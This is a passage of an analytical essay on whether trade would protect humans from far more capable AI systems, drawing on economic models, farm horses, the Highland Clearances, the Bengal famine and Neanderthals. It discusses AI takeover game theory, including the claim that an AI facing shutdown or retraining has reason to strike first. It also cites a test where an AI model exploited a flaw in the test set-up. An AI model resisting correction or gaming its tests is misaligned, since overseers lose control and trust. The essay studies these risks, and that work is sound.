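The optimists' case is strongest when the value lies in people rather than in their goods. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the common claim that advanced AI would no more trade with us than we trade with insects. She thinks people who say this imagine trade as a swap of existing goods, which a strong party can always steal instead. But ants could also provide services, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue into cracks. We can't get these services by force, since the most we can do is kill the ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs.

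Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. One ant species takes about three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, or roughly 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Ants and humans would both gain from a deal, but Grace argues that it never happens because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay. AI systems can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't arise.

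Salib and Goldstein mention an animal partnership that does work. Cleaner fish swim into the mouths of predators, eat debris off their teeth, and come out unharmed. The predator could easily swallow one. But a cleaner fish is a small meal, and if it lives it can come back and clean again, so *g* exceeds *v* and the predator does better to let it live. This suggests that superior strength alone is not enough to make taking profitable.

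People take up more room than cleaner fish or ants do, relative to what they could offer a far more capable party. Builders who want the soil under an ant nest would dig it up even if the ants could offer to clean floors, unless the cleaning were worth more than the building. Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything we can eventually, and that we will then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. She adds that this needn't happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful. People may well remain useful in some niches for a while after that.

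The ability to communicate also makes threats possible. People, unlike ants, can understand an order backed by force, so a stronger party can use their skills by forcing them to work. Or it can take most of the land and keep hiring the people who remain. Having skills protects people from extermination more reliably than it protects their property.

Even willing workers may not be worth hiring if the employer is much faster than they are. If an AI could do a job with $10 of computing, but needed $12 of computing to explain the job to a person, check the result and correct it, it would lose $2 by using the person's help, even if the person worked for free. Cheaper computing wouldn't change this comparison, because it would lower both costs in proportion. Hiring the person becomes even less worthwhile if the AI learns to do the job with less computation but still has to explain it at the same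 length. If the person takes a day to do what the AI could do in a minute, everything that depends on the result also has to wait. People will probably keep jobs longest if the work is easy to describe and check and nobody needs it in a hurry.

Getting out of the way is one service that needs almost no supervision. Grace suggests we might put out a plate of honey in the garden if the ants would all leave the house. But we wouldn't offer honey worth more to us than the trouble of removing the ants ourselves.

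### What a weaker party can keep by bargaining

Fighting uses up resources, so there is usually an agreement that both sides prefer to it. Suppose that in the first example conquest would cost 500. Conquest is then worth 1,500 to the stronger party, and trade only 200. The weaker party can still avoid war by giving up land, or paying tribute, worth 65 a year. With the 10 from trade, the stronger party then gets 75 a year, which is worth 1,500, the same as conquest. The weaker party keeps land that is worth 35 a year to the other side.

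In general, it can keep land worth at most *g* + *rK*:

| Cost of conquest (*K*) | Most the weaker party can keep, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1,800 | 100 |
| 500 | 35 |
| 50 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 10 |

The stronger party can gain more from a bargain than from a war, but the less it would lose by fighting, the worse the bargain gets for the weaker party. These terms are also the best the weaker party could hope for. A people facing conquest can't fall back on self-sufficiency as Ricardo's countries could. Its only alternative may be death, and it would then agree to give up far more than 65. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) makes a related point with a formal model in which two parties choose between productive and coercive activity, with no law to protect either of them. They may cooperate even if they meet only once, but one may still dominate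 the other.

Economists have found several reasons to reach an agreement instead of fighting, besides avoiding the direct losses of war. In *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) point out that most people dislike large gambles, and that a victor who drives out the population may end up with more land than its workers can farm. Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney used a similar comparison between fighting and bargaining to explain when settlers in North America bought land and when they fought for it.

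Garfinkel and Skaperdas also show why parties who know all this may fight anyway. They consider two equally matched sides over two periods. If the sides settle, each must arm again in the second period, because nobody can enforce a promise to disarm. If they fight, the winner owns everything and no longer needs weapons. The sides would always settle if only the present mattered. When the second period matters as much as the first and weapons are fairly effective, both sides expect to do better by fighting if war destroys less than a fifth of what they are fighting over.

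A population too weak to threaten anyone doesn't give its neighbour this reason for war, since the neighbour hardly needs to arm against it. But it can't hold the neighbour to the agreement. If the cost of conquest later falls from 500 to 50, the neighbour can demand most of the land it previously left alone.

Property rules might stop the strong from robbing the weak. Strong parties that trade with one another need to know who owns what, and a party that robs the weak may alarm its equals, who can't be sure that the robbery will stop there. Breaking the rules could then harm the robber far more than the fighting itself. Armstrong remarks that even if the United States stood to gain by invading Britain, its government would have great difficulty persuading its elites and voters to support the invasion. Keeping separate laws for the weak would also be a nuisance once general ones were in place.

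This could give real protection, but only if there are several strong parties with different aims. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one AI with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker. Such copies would have little need for property rules among themselves. A rule can also leave outsiders unprotected without making insiders feel less secure, if everyone can tell the two groups apart. It would usually be clear which party was human.

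### When the poorer side wins

The comparison between taking and trading treats the weaker party as an obstacle with a price. Models of conflict let it choose how hard to fight. In the standard version, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out, each side divides its resources between production and weapons. Then the sides contest everything they have produced. If they spend *G*₁ and *G*₂ on weapons, the first side's share is

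*G*₁^*m* / (*G*₁^*m* + *G*₂^*m*)

where *m* measures how decisive an advantage in weapons is.

Suppose one side has resources of 120 and the other has 80, both are equally productive, and *m* is 1. Each does best by spending 50 on weapons. They then produce 70 and 30, and each ends up with half of the total of 100. The poorer side started with 40% of the resources but gets an equal share of the output because it put a much larger fraction of its resources into fighting. Hirshleifer (1991) named this effect in *The Paradox of Power* and used it to explain why political struggles often redistribute income from the rich to the poor.

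Differences in productivity have a similar effect. Suppose both sides have resources of 100, but the first produces four times as much from each unit. It then gives up four times as much output for every weapon it makes. The less productive side arms twice as heavily, wins two-thirds of the combined output, and gets 167, compared with the 100 it could have produced alone. Its comparative advantage is in fighting, so Ricardo's principle, which is supposed to keep the two sides at peace, gives it a reason to arm.

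The next table shows how far this helps a population facing a vastly stronger neighbour. It applies the same model to sides with resources of 1,000 and 10. In every row, the smaller side spends everything on weapons. If left alone, it would have produced 10.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Effect of the larger side's weapons, per unit spent | Smaller side's share | Smaller side's income |
|---|---|---|---|
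| 1 | the same | 10% | 90.5 |
| 3 | the same | 1.4% | 13.7 |
| 4 | the same | 0.9% | 8.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 times greater | 0.3% | 3.2 |

In the first row, a side with a hundredth of its rival's resources gets nine times what it could have made in peace. Hirshleifer noted, however, that the richer side does gain ground when conflict is decisive enough, as in the third row. The last row covers the case that matters most when one party is more capable at nearly everything. The paradox depends on both sides getting similar force from the same resources, so it applies more to rich and poor than to a people with rifles and a people with spears. The first row is also less inviting if the shares are read as chances of victory, because the weaker population then has one chance in ten of winning everything and nine in ten of losing everything.

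Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, leave out fighting altogether. They rank everyone by strength and let each person take anything from anyone weaker at no cost, so *K* is zero. An equilibrium is a distribution of goods in which nobody wants anything that a weaker person holds. They prove that one always exists. The strongest person takes whatever bundle they like best, the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. Under fairly standard assumptions about tastes, this is the only equilibrium. It is also efficient in the same sense as Coles and Hammond's market, where landless farmers starved.

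In this jungle, the weak get only what is left after the strong have taken all they can use. If there are ten sacks of grain and the two strongest people can use six and three, the third gets one. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that everyone has such a limit, on the ground that a person can consume only so much. They acknowledge that without it the strongest would take everything, and that the desire for wealth may be unlimited.

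In his argument about sunlight, Yudkowsky in effect denies that AIs would have that limit. He expects companies to replace any AI that is content with a little energy, because a more driven one will earn them more. As evidence of this drive, he cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's set-up, launched a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This is good evidence that the model persists at an assigned task, but weaker evidence that an AI would always want more energy. Still, one contented AI wouldn't be enough to save the last sack of grain, because all of the strong parties would have to be contented.

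In the jungle, the strong could also harm the weak through carelessness. When Piccione and Rubinstein add production to the model, Piccione notes that the strongest person might satisfy his or her wants with materials that a weaker person needs, even if other materials would have served as well. Rubinstein considers the objection that nobody can simply take labour as they can other goods, and answers that the long history of slavery shows otherwise.

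### Legal rights for AI systems

If taking is tempting because trade brings in too little, one remedy is to make trade more valuable and more secure. Salib and Goldstein propose to do this by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. At present companies own their AIs and may shut down or retrain any that pursue the wrong goals. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect the AI to strike have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein assign each side these payoffs:

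| | Other side attacks | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a bare right not to be switched off would help. It would benefit AIs only at people's expense, so AIs couldn't count on people to respect it for long.

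A court can enforce small contracts, and both sides gain from each one. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein assign each exchange a payoff of 3 for each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack.

This calculation doesn't discount future exchanges, but discounting them wouldn't change the result much. At a discount rate of 5%, 5,000 today is worth as much as 250 a year, which takes only 84 exchanges a year to match. An economy with billions of transactions would easily exceed that. The value of the seized resources matters more. If an AI could use them so well that they were worth 5 million to it, it would need more than 83,000 exchanges a year, at the same value per exchange, for trade to be the better choice.

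Even with the original payoffs, each side must trust the other. If one side attacks, the other gets nothing by trading peacefully and 1,000 by fighting back. Each will therefore refrain from attacking only if it expects the other to do the same. Contract rights give both sides a reason to expect this, since each can see how much the other would lose by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein limit the proposal to AIs of "moderate power", which might defeat humanity but couldn't count on it. The argument is strong for these AIs because rights would give them a lawful way to get computing power they might otherwise steal, and property they would lose in a war. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might have nothing to fear from attacking and nothing it needed to buy. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful to some AIs that are far more capable than humans, which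 would delay the point when an AI has no reason to trade. But usefulness alone is enough only while *g* is larger than *v*. Otherwise people also need an attack to risk failure or bring losses for the AI, and an AI that does well out of lawful trade will have more and more to spend on reducing both.

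## Labour that lost its market: horses, Highland tenants and famine victims

A population can lose its livelihood even when nobody attacks it and the courts uphold every title and contract. This happened to American farm horses, small tenants in the Scottish Highlands, and rural workers in Bengal. All three could still do the same work as before, but either that work no longer paid for their keep or somebody else would pay more for the land.

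### The farm horse

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the tractor in American farming. By 1959 the number had fallen by 89%.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1959 | 3.0 million |
| 2022 | 2.7 million, including donkeys |

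The 1940 figure is from Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a government survey. The next two are from the farm census table *Horses and Mules*, and the last is from USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture*. *Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper item, dates the decline of horses from 1915 and of mules from 1925. Mules worked mainly in the South, where tractors came late.

A horse had only its pulling power to sell, and it needed food, shelter, shoes, harness and somebody's time. *The Horse and the Tractor* (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, 1921) reports that feed made up 72% of the cost of keeping a horse on Illinois farms studied between 1913 and 1918. Hopkins, in *Horses, tractors and farm equipment*, found that a horse in Iowa typically cost about $90 a year to keep, three-quarters of it for feed. Each farm horse ate the crop from about three acres. In 1915 the United States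 used 93 million acres of cropland, all of it owned by people, to feed its horses and mules, and 14 million of those acres fed animals in cities and mines.

A horse in 1950 could pull as much as a horse in 1915, but it had to eat all year, while a tractor burned fuel only when it ran. Handschin and his colleagues remarked that a farmer could end the expense of a hired man by laying him off when there was no work. To end the expense of a horse, the farmer had to sell it. The horses in their study worked an average of 928 hours a year. Once a tractor had taken over the ploughing, a horse worked fewer hours for the same feed, so each hour cost more. The table combines the Iowa cost with different numbers of working hours per year. It is only a rough guide because the farms and dates don't match.

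| Hours worked in a year | Cost of each hour at $90 a year |
|---|---|
| 928 | 10 cents |
| 400 | 23 cents |
| 100 | 90 cents |

By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year, which puts them near the bottom row. The remaining jobs were the ones we would expect from comparative advantage, since horses compared better with tractors at planting than at ploughing. Csorba found that the animals mostly pulled light implements such as planters and cultivators, and horse-drawn planters still covered 12% of the land sown with corn and cotton planters. But farmers didn't need horses for enough days to justify a year's feed.

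Feed also got cheaper, because tractors raised farm output and each horse they replaced freed three acres of land. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* uses this point against economists who expect that new work will always appear for people. They reason that machines make goods cheaper, so consumers have money left to spend on other things, which creates jobs for displaced workers. The same reasoning would apply to a horse's oats and apples, yet cheaper feed didn't save the horse.

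If the price of feed halves, keeping the $90 horse costs about $56 a year, because feed is only three-quarters of the cost. If the value of its work also halves, from $90 to $45, its owner loses $11 a year. Cheaper food therefore protects a worker only if the price of the work falls more slowly than the total cost of living. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, in The Geography of Transport Systems, quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who wrote that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

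After inflation, a mature horse in 1925 sold for less than half its 1915 price, which amounted to a pay cut for horses. Olmstead and Rhode argue that earlier studies found so little difference in cost between horses and tractors because horse prices kept falling until farmers could just about justify using horses. Even in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, where only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, horse prices had halved in five years because northern farms and cities no longer needed their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped to the South the horses they took in part-exchange.

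The number of animals at work was a late sign of the change. Horses and mules still supplied 60% of the pulling power on farms in 1930. But by the mid-1920s they made up only 15% to 30% of farmers' investment in new pulling power, except in the worst years of the Depression.

### Who else is like a horse

Clark notes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, after seventy years of competition from steam. Railways had long since taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still pulled ploughs and canal boats and carried goods over short distances. Then the internal combustion engine replaced them in nearly all their work, and by 1924 fewer than two million remained. Human wages have also survived two centuries of machines that could do some of people's work, but the example of horses shows that this is little evidence that wages would survive a machine that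 could do almost every human task.

Early tractors couldn't do all of a horse's work. They were huge and couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could, and rubber tyres, which arrived in the 1930s, let tractors haul loads on roads. Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s. Horses lost their tasks one at a time over about thirty years, and for most of that period some farm jobs still required them.

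Economists who reject the comparison point out that people can do things horses couldn't. Horses couldn't drive tractors, so better machinery never made them more productive in the way it did farmers, and they couldn't learn another trade. The tractor is a direct test of this difference because it also displaced people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it saved the work of 1.7 million farm workers, a quarter of farm employment at the time. Csorba mentions that jobs off the farm were drawing people away and helping neighbours to merge their land. Farmhands could move to other work because the tractor couldn't type or build houses. This is a strong argument against predicting mass unemployment from a machine with limited abilities, but a weaker one if the machine can learn the next trade as quickly as a person can, especially if its owners can copy it cheaply.

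Horses also owned nothing. Three acres would have fed each horse indefinitely, whatever its labour was worth. If it had owned that land, it could have lived off it, or let it to a farmer and bought hay with the rent. Instead, tractors freed 79 million acres of farmland used for feed crops for other uses. Only people with nothing but their labour to sell are in a comparable position.

The last difference is that horses existed because people chose to breed them. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing one to the age of three. When the price is lower than the cost, it makes more sense to buy a grown horse than to raise a colt. They estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio of price to cost reduced the number of colts, relative to the number of horses, by 7% to 9%. By about 1930, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed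 to keep numbers steady. The average horse or mule was nine years old in 1923 and over twelve and a half in 1935.

The horse population fell mostly because fewer foals were born. Of the 314,000 animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected slaughterhouses killed 19,000, or 6%. That share rose to nearly half in 1956, mostly to make dog and cat food. Some farmers kept old horses out of affection. Optimists can fairly say that nobody breeds people for profit, so a fall in the value of labour wouldn't automatically shrink the human population. But this makes the problem harder in one way, because farmers could avoid a surplus of horses by breeding fewer, while people who are already alive need to eat.

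Horse numbers have partly recovered, though in a different line of work. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA* estimates that the country has 6.65 million horses. The farm census counts far fewer because it leaves out riding schools, boarding stables and very small operations, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). In Maryland, only about one horse in thirty does traditional work. Most of the rest race, compete or carry people who ride for pleasure, and their owners spend money on them rather than make money from them. Horses survive in large numbers today because people like them, and that protection doesn't depend on how productive they are.

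### The Highland Clearances

Between about 1760 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands removed thousands of tenant families from inland valleys, mostly to make room for sheep. The tenants lived mainly on the oats and potatoes they grew, and could sell black cattle, some labour and any surplus from their plots. Many families had farmed the same valley for generations and believed that clan membership gave them a right to stay, but the law recognised no such right. The chief owned the land, and most small tenants held it from year to year, so he could evict them if he gave proper notice.

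Sheep paid better because they needed so few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valley produces 300 a year and supports fifty families who need 5 each. They eat 250 and can pay at most 50 in rent. As a sheep farm, the valley produces only 200, but it needs only five shepherds' families, who eat 25. The sheep farmer takes another 25, which leaves 150 for the landlord. The landlord can therefore treble the rent by choosing a use that produces less, mostly because the valley no longer feeds the other forty-five families. Whether the country gains depends on what those families can produce elsewhere. Total output rises from 300 to 425 if each produces 5 in another trade, but falls to 200 if they find no work.

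Real sheep farms probably did better than the one in the example. Sir John Sinclair, a Highland landowner and agricultural reformer, reckoned in the 1790s that the hills sold £200,000 to £300,000 worth of lean cattle a year. He thought the same ground could yield twice as much in mutton and, if stocked with Cheviot sheep, £900,000 worth of wool as well. Sinclair was promoting the Cheviot, so his figures are on the high side. But rents did rise steeply where sheep came in. The historian T. M. Devine found that rents on the Glengarry estate, one of the first to let land to southern sheep farmers, rose 472% between 1768 and 1802. Rising cattle prices and wartime inflation caused some of that increase, so it overstates the difference between the two kinds of tenant.

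Nobody kept a count of evictions across the Highlands. The largest took place in the county of Sutherland, where Devine estimates that the estate moved 6,000 to 10,000 people between 1807 and 1821. Karl Marx, in *Capital*, gave 15,000. Even 6,000 was about a quarter of the county's population. Most of these people went to the coast, and few left the county at first. The census counted 23,629 inhabitants in 1811 and 23,840 in 1821. The estate gave the families small plots, called crofts, on poor land by the sea and expected them to earn the rest of their living by fishing.

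In the Hebrides and along the west coast, the extra work was often making kelp. Workers gathered seaweed and burned it to an ash that manufacturers used to make soap and glass. When war with France interrupted supplies of Spanish ash, the price rose to about £20 a ton. Landlords paid the workers around £2 or £3 of that and kept most of the rest after freight. Crofts were often too small to support a family, so tenants had little choice but to do this work.

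While kelp was profitable, landlords wanted people to stay. They lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which set standards for emigrant ships and more than doubled the fare to North America. The Act's stated purpose was humane, and conditions on the ships were often terrible, but it also kept cheap labour on the beaches. Then peace returned, Britain cut the duties on foreign ash and salt, and chemists learned to make soda from salt. By the early 1830s kelp sold for less than £5 a ton. The estates now had far more people than they could use, and some landlords began to pay their tenants' fares overseas.

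Kelp therefore softened the loss for a generation but made the next loss worse, because it encouraged families to divide their crofts and live on potatoes. In 1846 blight destroyed the potato crop. Far fewer people died than in Ireland, because churches, charities, the government and some landlords supplied food. Over the next ten years, landlords and an emigration society helped about 16,000 people to leave, mainly for Canada and Australia. Many eventually did well there, but some families had not left freely, because they had to choose between a free passage and eviction.

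### Bengal in 1943

Between 1.5 and 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, in a province of British India with about 60 million inhabitants. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen asked why the famine killed people in some occupations and spared those in others. He defined a person's exchange entitlement as the range of goods they can get by trading what they own, including their ability to work, or by using it in production. People starve when that range no longer includes enough food. This can happen because they grow less, or because what they sell buys less food than before.

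Sen estimated that cash wages for farm labourers in Bengal in 1943 were about 25% higher than before the war, but that food grains cost nearly four times as much. A day's work therefore bought 32% of the grain it had bought earlier. A family that had previously spent half its income on grain could now buy only about 65% of its usual amount, even if it still found work and spent all its income on grain.

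In December 1942, rice in Calcutta sold wholesale for 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms). By the following August it cost 37 rupees, and much more in some rural districts. Japan had conquered Burma and cut off its rice, a cyclone had struck the coast, and the government was printing money and buying food for the war. Officials had also removed or destroyed boats that an invading army might use, so fishermen and boatmen lost their work.

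Surveys after the famine found the most destitution among fishermen, transport workers, farm labourers, craftsmen and people who husked rice for a living. Barbers and others who provided services also suffered, because customers struggling to buy rice put off haircuts. The barbers were as skilled as ever and still had a comparative advantage in cutting hair. Peasants who grew rice on their own land were much safer, and so were sharecroppers, who worked on other people's land for part of the crop. Most sharecroppers were nearly as poor as the labourers, but they were paid in rice, so a rise in its price didn't reduce how much they could eat.

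Sen also made the stronger claim that Bengal hadn't been especially short of food. By his figures, the supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. If so, panic, speculation and wartime spending had shifted food away from the poor. Many historians don't accept this. Peter Bowbrick and Mark Tauger argue that the official crop forecasts were unreliable and missed much of the damage from a fungal disease in the winter harvest of 1942. Cormac Ó Gráda, in *Eating People Is Wrong*, also finds a serious shortage, and points out that the authorities found little hoarded rice when they searched for it in 1943. He thinks the main failure was the British government's unwillingness to divert shipping and food from the war.

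The critics have the stronger case, since Sen's figure for supply depends on harvest estimates that few officials trusted even then. But his account of who died is sound even if the harvest was bad. When rice is short, the people who can't afford it go without, and in Bengal those were people whose wages had fallen relative to the price of food. Sen's theory also never required supply to be normal. The dispute matters most for judging what would have saved people. If Bengal had enough rice, giving money to the poor could have been sufficient, whereas a large shortage would have required food from outside as well.

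Generally, nobody broke the law by letting labourers starve. Shopkeepers owned their rice and could sell it to whoever paid most. Sen ended his main argument by writing that "starvation deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance". In Coles and Hammond's model market, people also starved without anyone breaking the law, even though there was no crop failure.

### What made a difference

All three groups kept a comparative advantage in something, but it didn't secure them a living. Those who fared best had a source of food that didn't depend on selling their labour, or could take their labour to a market where it was worth more.

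A small holding protects a family well against low wages, but not against a crisis long enough to use up everything else they have. Rice growers in Bengal could mostly feed themselves during the famine, but many had to sell land to do so. An estimated 260,000 families lost all their rice land, according to a survey led by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. These families faced the next bad year as labourers.

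Migration helped displaced workers only if there was demand for their labour elsewhere. It helped American farmhands and, with more hardship, many Highlanders. Starving villagers from rural Bengal walked to Calcutta, where employers in war industries were supplying their own workers with subsidised rice. The villagers had no such employer, and thousands died in the streets.

Relief could succeed even when labour was worth almost nothing. Charity kept most Highlanders alive after 1846. When drought ruined the harvest in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1973, the government gave public works jobs to almost five million people at the peak, and there was no disaster on the scale of Bengal's. The roads and ponds the workers built may not have been worth their wages, but the wages let them buy food, which gave traders a reason to bring it in.

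Sen credits such efforts to elections and a free press, because a government that can lose office has a strong reason to prevent starvation. Only a minority of Bengal's people could vote in 1943, and they couldn't dismiss the government in London. In the Highlands, most crofters couldn't vote until 1884. The next year, they elected several members of Parliament who had campaigned for them, and in 1886 Parliament barred landlords from evicting crofters who paid their rent and set up a commission to fix fair rents. The crofters gained this protection even though their work was worth no more than before, but sheep farmers and deer hunters kept most of the land that earlier tenants had lost.

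## The replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans

Highland tenants and Bengali labourers lost their livelihoods in economies that had courts, prices and eventually voters. Neanderthals had none of these, and they disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans moving into Europe. In 2005 three economists proposed that trade had caused the replacement. Their theory gives little reason to think trade would protect a weaker population, because in it trade makes the traders more numerous and leaves everyone else short of food.

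### Contact and interbreeding

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago. Modern humans evolved in Africa and spread into Eurasia between about 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. They had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, and Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. The two could therefore have met there over a period of up to 7,000 years, or 280 generations. The overlap in any one place may have been much shorter. Radiocarbon dates on bone tools from Belgium suggest that Neanderthals there had disappeared before modern humans arrived. Modern humans also outlasted the Denisovans of Asia and small-bodied human species on the islands of Flores and Luzon.

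The two populations certainly met somewhere, because they had children together. People with ancestry from outside sub-Saharan Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites two recent estimates of when most of the interbreeding happened, 50,500 to 43,500 years ago and 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) notes that all 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry. Four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

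Successful interbreeding was still rare. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) simulated how modern humans spread across Europe and compared the results with 715 ancient genomes. The simulations matched the genomes best when fewer than 0.8% of contacts produced fertile offspring. A contact is a step in the simulation, not a meeting between two people, and the model can't show whether couples rarely formed or their children rarely survived.

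The children of these couples seem to have left descendants mostly among modern humans. Researchers now have DNA from the cell nuclei of 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and have found no recent modern human ancestor for any of them. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that mixed children usually grew up in modern human groups.

### The last Neanderthals

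Late Neanderthals were few, and their mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, was very similar. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences belonged to a single lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. Neanderthals had apparently retreated there during a cold period and then spread out again, replacing most of the older lineages. At Goyet cave in Belgium, Neanderthals who lived within about 4,000 years of one another had nearly as much variety in this DNA as late Neanderthals from Spain to the Caucasus.

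The same study finds that the number of breeding Neanderthals fell steeply from about 44,500 years ago, reaching its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. This evidence is weaker than a count of people would be, because it comes from mitochondrial DNA, which is a tiny part of the genome, and maternal lines can die out by chance. But the fall came soon after modern humans arrived.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found evidence of a healthier population in the DNA of 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France. One of them, from Goyet, lived about 45,000 years ago and left an unusually complete genome. It shows no sign that the parents were close relatives, unlike the genomes of some earlier Neanderthals in Siberia. Harmful mutations hadn't built up either, which counts against a slow genetic decline. The two studies can both be right, because a collapse that began 44,500 years ago would leave no trace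 in somebody who lived before it. For the same reason, the Goyet genome can't rule out inbreeding among the last few generations of Neanderthals.

### Did the two populations trade?

Archaeologists have not yet found an object that one population clearly made and the other clearly got by exchange. The best-known candidates come from the Grotte du Renne, a cave at Arcy-sur-Cure in Burgundy. Excavators there found pierced animal teeth, ivory rings and bone awls in layers that also held Neanderthal teeth. The stone tools in these layers belong to the Châtelperronian, a toolmaking style found in France and northern Spain shortly before the Neanderthals disappeared.

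In 1996 Jean-Jacques Hublin and colleagues identified a skull bone from the cave as Neanderthal and suggested that its occupants might have traded for their ornaments with modern humans, who made similar ones. But the cave also contained waste from working ivory and bone, so at least some of these objects were made there. The Neanderthals could have been imitating their new neighbours, which would have required contact but not trade. Francesco d'Errico, João Zilhão and colleagues argued in 1998 that the Neanderthals had invented the ornaments themselves, because the techniques differed from those of modern humans and seemed to predate modern humans' arrival. The argument from timing is weaker now that modern humans are known to have reached Europe earlier than was thought in 1998.

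It's also possible that the ornaments never belonged to Neanderthals. When Thomas Higham and colleagues redated the site in 2010, some objects from the Châtelperronian layers turned out to be only about 21,000 years old, so they had evidently sunk from higher layers. Researchers who attribute the ornaments to Neanderthals replied that few other objects typical of the higher layers had moved down, and that the ornaments were most common near the bottom of the Châtelperronian deposit. Hublin's team then published more dates, which mostly fit the layers the samples came from. More recently, anthropologists attributed a newborn's hip bone from one of the Châtelperronian layers to a modern human. Finding bones of both populations in one layer might mean that they shared the cave, that they used it centuries apart, or that something later disturbed the soil. Shao and colleagues treat the question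 of who made Châtelperronian tools as still open.

Exchange has the least support of these explanations, because of the workshop waste. Pierced shells reported in 2025 from a Châtelperronian layer at Saint-Césaire, in western France, don't change this. They came from a coast that was then about 100 kilometres away, but nobody knows whether a Neanderthal carried them inland, or whether the shells changed hands on the way.

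Stone is more common than ornaments, and geologists can often tell which outcrop it came from. Jehanne Féblot-Augustins compiled the distances that stone was moved across much of Europe. She found that Neanderthals in the west made most of their tools from stone found within a few kilometres and rarely used any from more than 100 kilometres away, while some of the stone used by Neanderthals in central Europe came from more than 200 kilometres away. Early modern humans moved stone long distances more often, and took seashells several hundred kilometres inland. *Homo economicus?* (2005), The Economist's account of the trade theory, treats such finds as evidence that modern humans were trading 40,000 years ago.

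Modern humans may well have traded with one another over long distances, but the distance stone travelled doesn't prove it. Someone who walks 20 kilometres a day covers 200 in ten days, and hunters who followed herds could have picked up stone on the way. A press summary of the theory on Newswise also cites long-range imports by the Gravettians, but their culture began thousands of years after the last Neanderthals. Even if modern humans did trade with one another, that wouldn't show whether they traded with Neanderthals. The only evidence that they did is a few disputed ornaments.

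### How trade could displace outsiders

The theory that trade helped modern humans replace Neanderthals does not require trade between the two populations. *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (Horan, Bulte and Shogren, 2005) models two populations that hunt the same animals, in which people who get more meat raise more children. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, 2022) summarises the argument. If nobody trades, the population whose members are less able hunters and workers eventually dies out. If modern humans divide their labour and trade among themselves but Neanderthals do not, modern humans can drive the Neanderthals to extinction even if modern humans are individually less able.

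An example with invented numbers shows why. When game is plentiful, a good modern human hunter working full time brings in 12 units of meat and a poor one brings in 6. Half of each population are good hunters and half are poor. Everyone also needs warm clothes, and making them takes anyone half their time. Without trade, modern humans spend the other half hunting and get 6 or 3 units, an average of 4.5. Neanderthals are better hunters, who would bring in 14 or 7 units full time, so they average 5.25. Each person in either population needs 3 units to live and replace themselves.

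If the good modern hunters hunt all the time and the poor ones make clothes for both, each pair gets 12 units of meat instead of 9, so the average rises to 6 per person. Both partners gain at any price between 3 and 6 units of meat for a set of clothes, as England and Portugal did in Ricardo's example.

Each population grows until it has thinned out the game so much that its members get only 3 units each.

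| Population | Meat per head when game is plentiful | Game left when the population stops growing |
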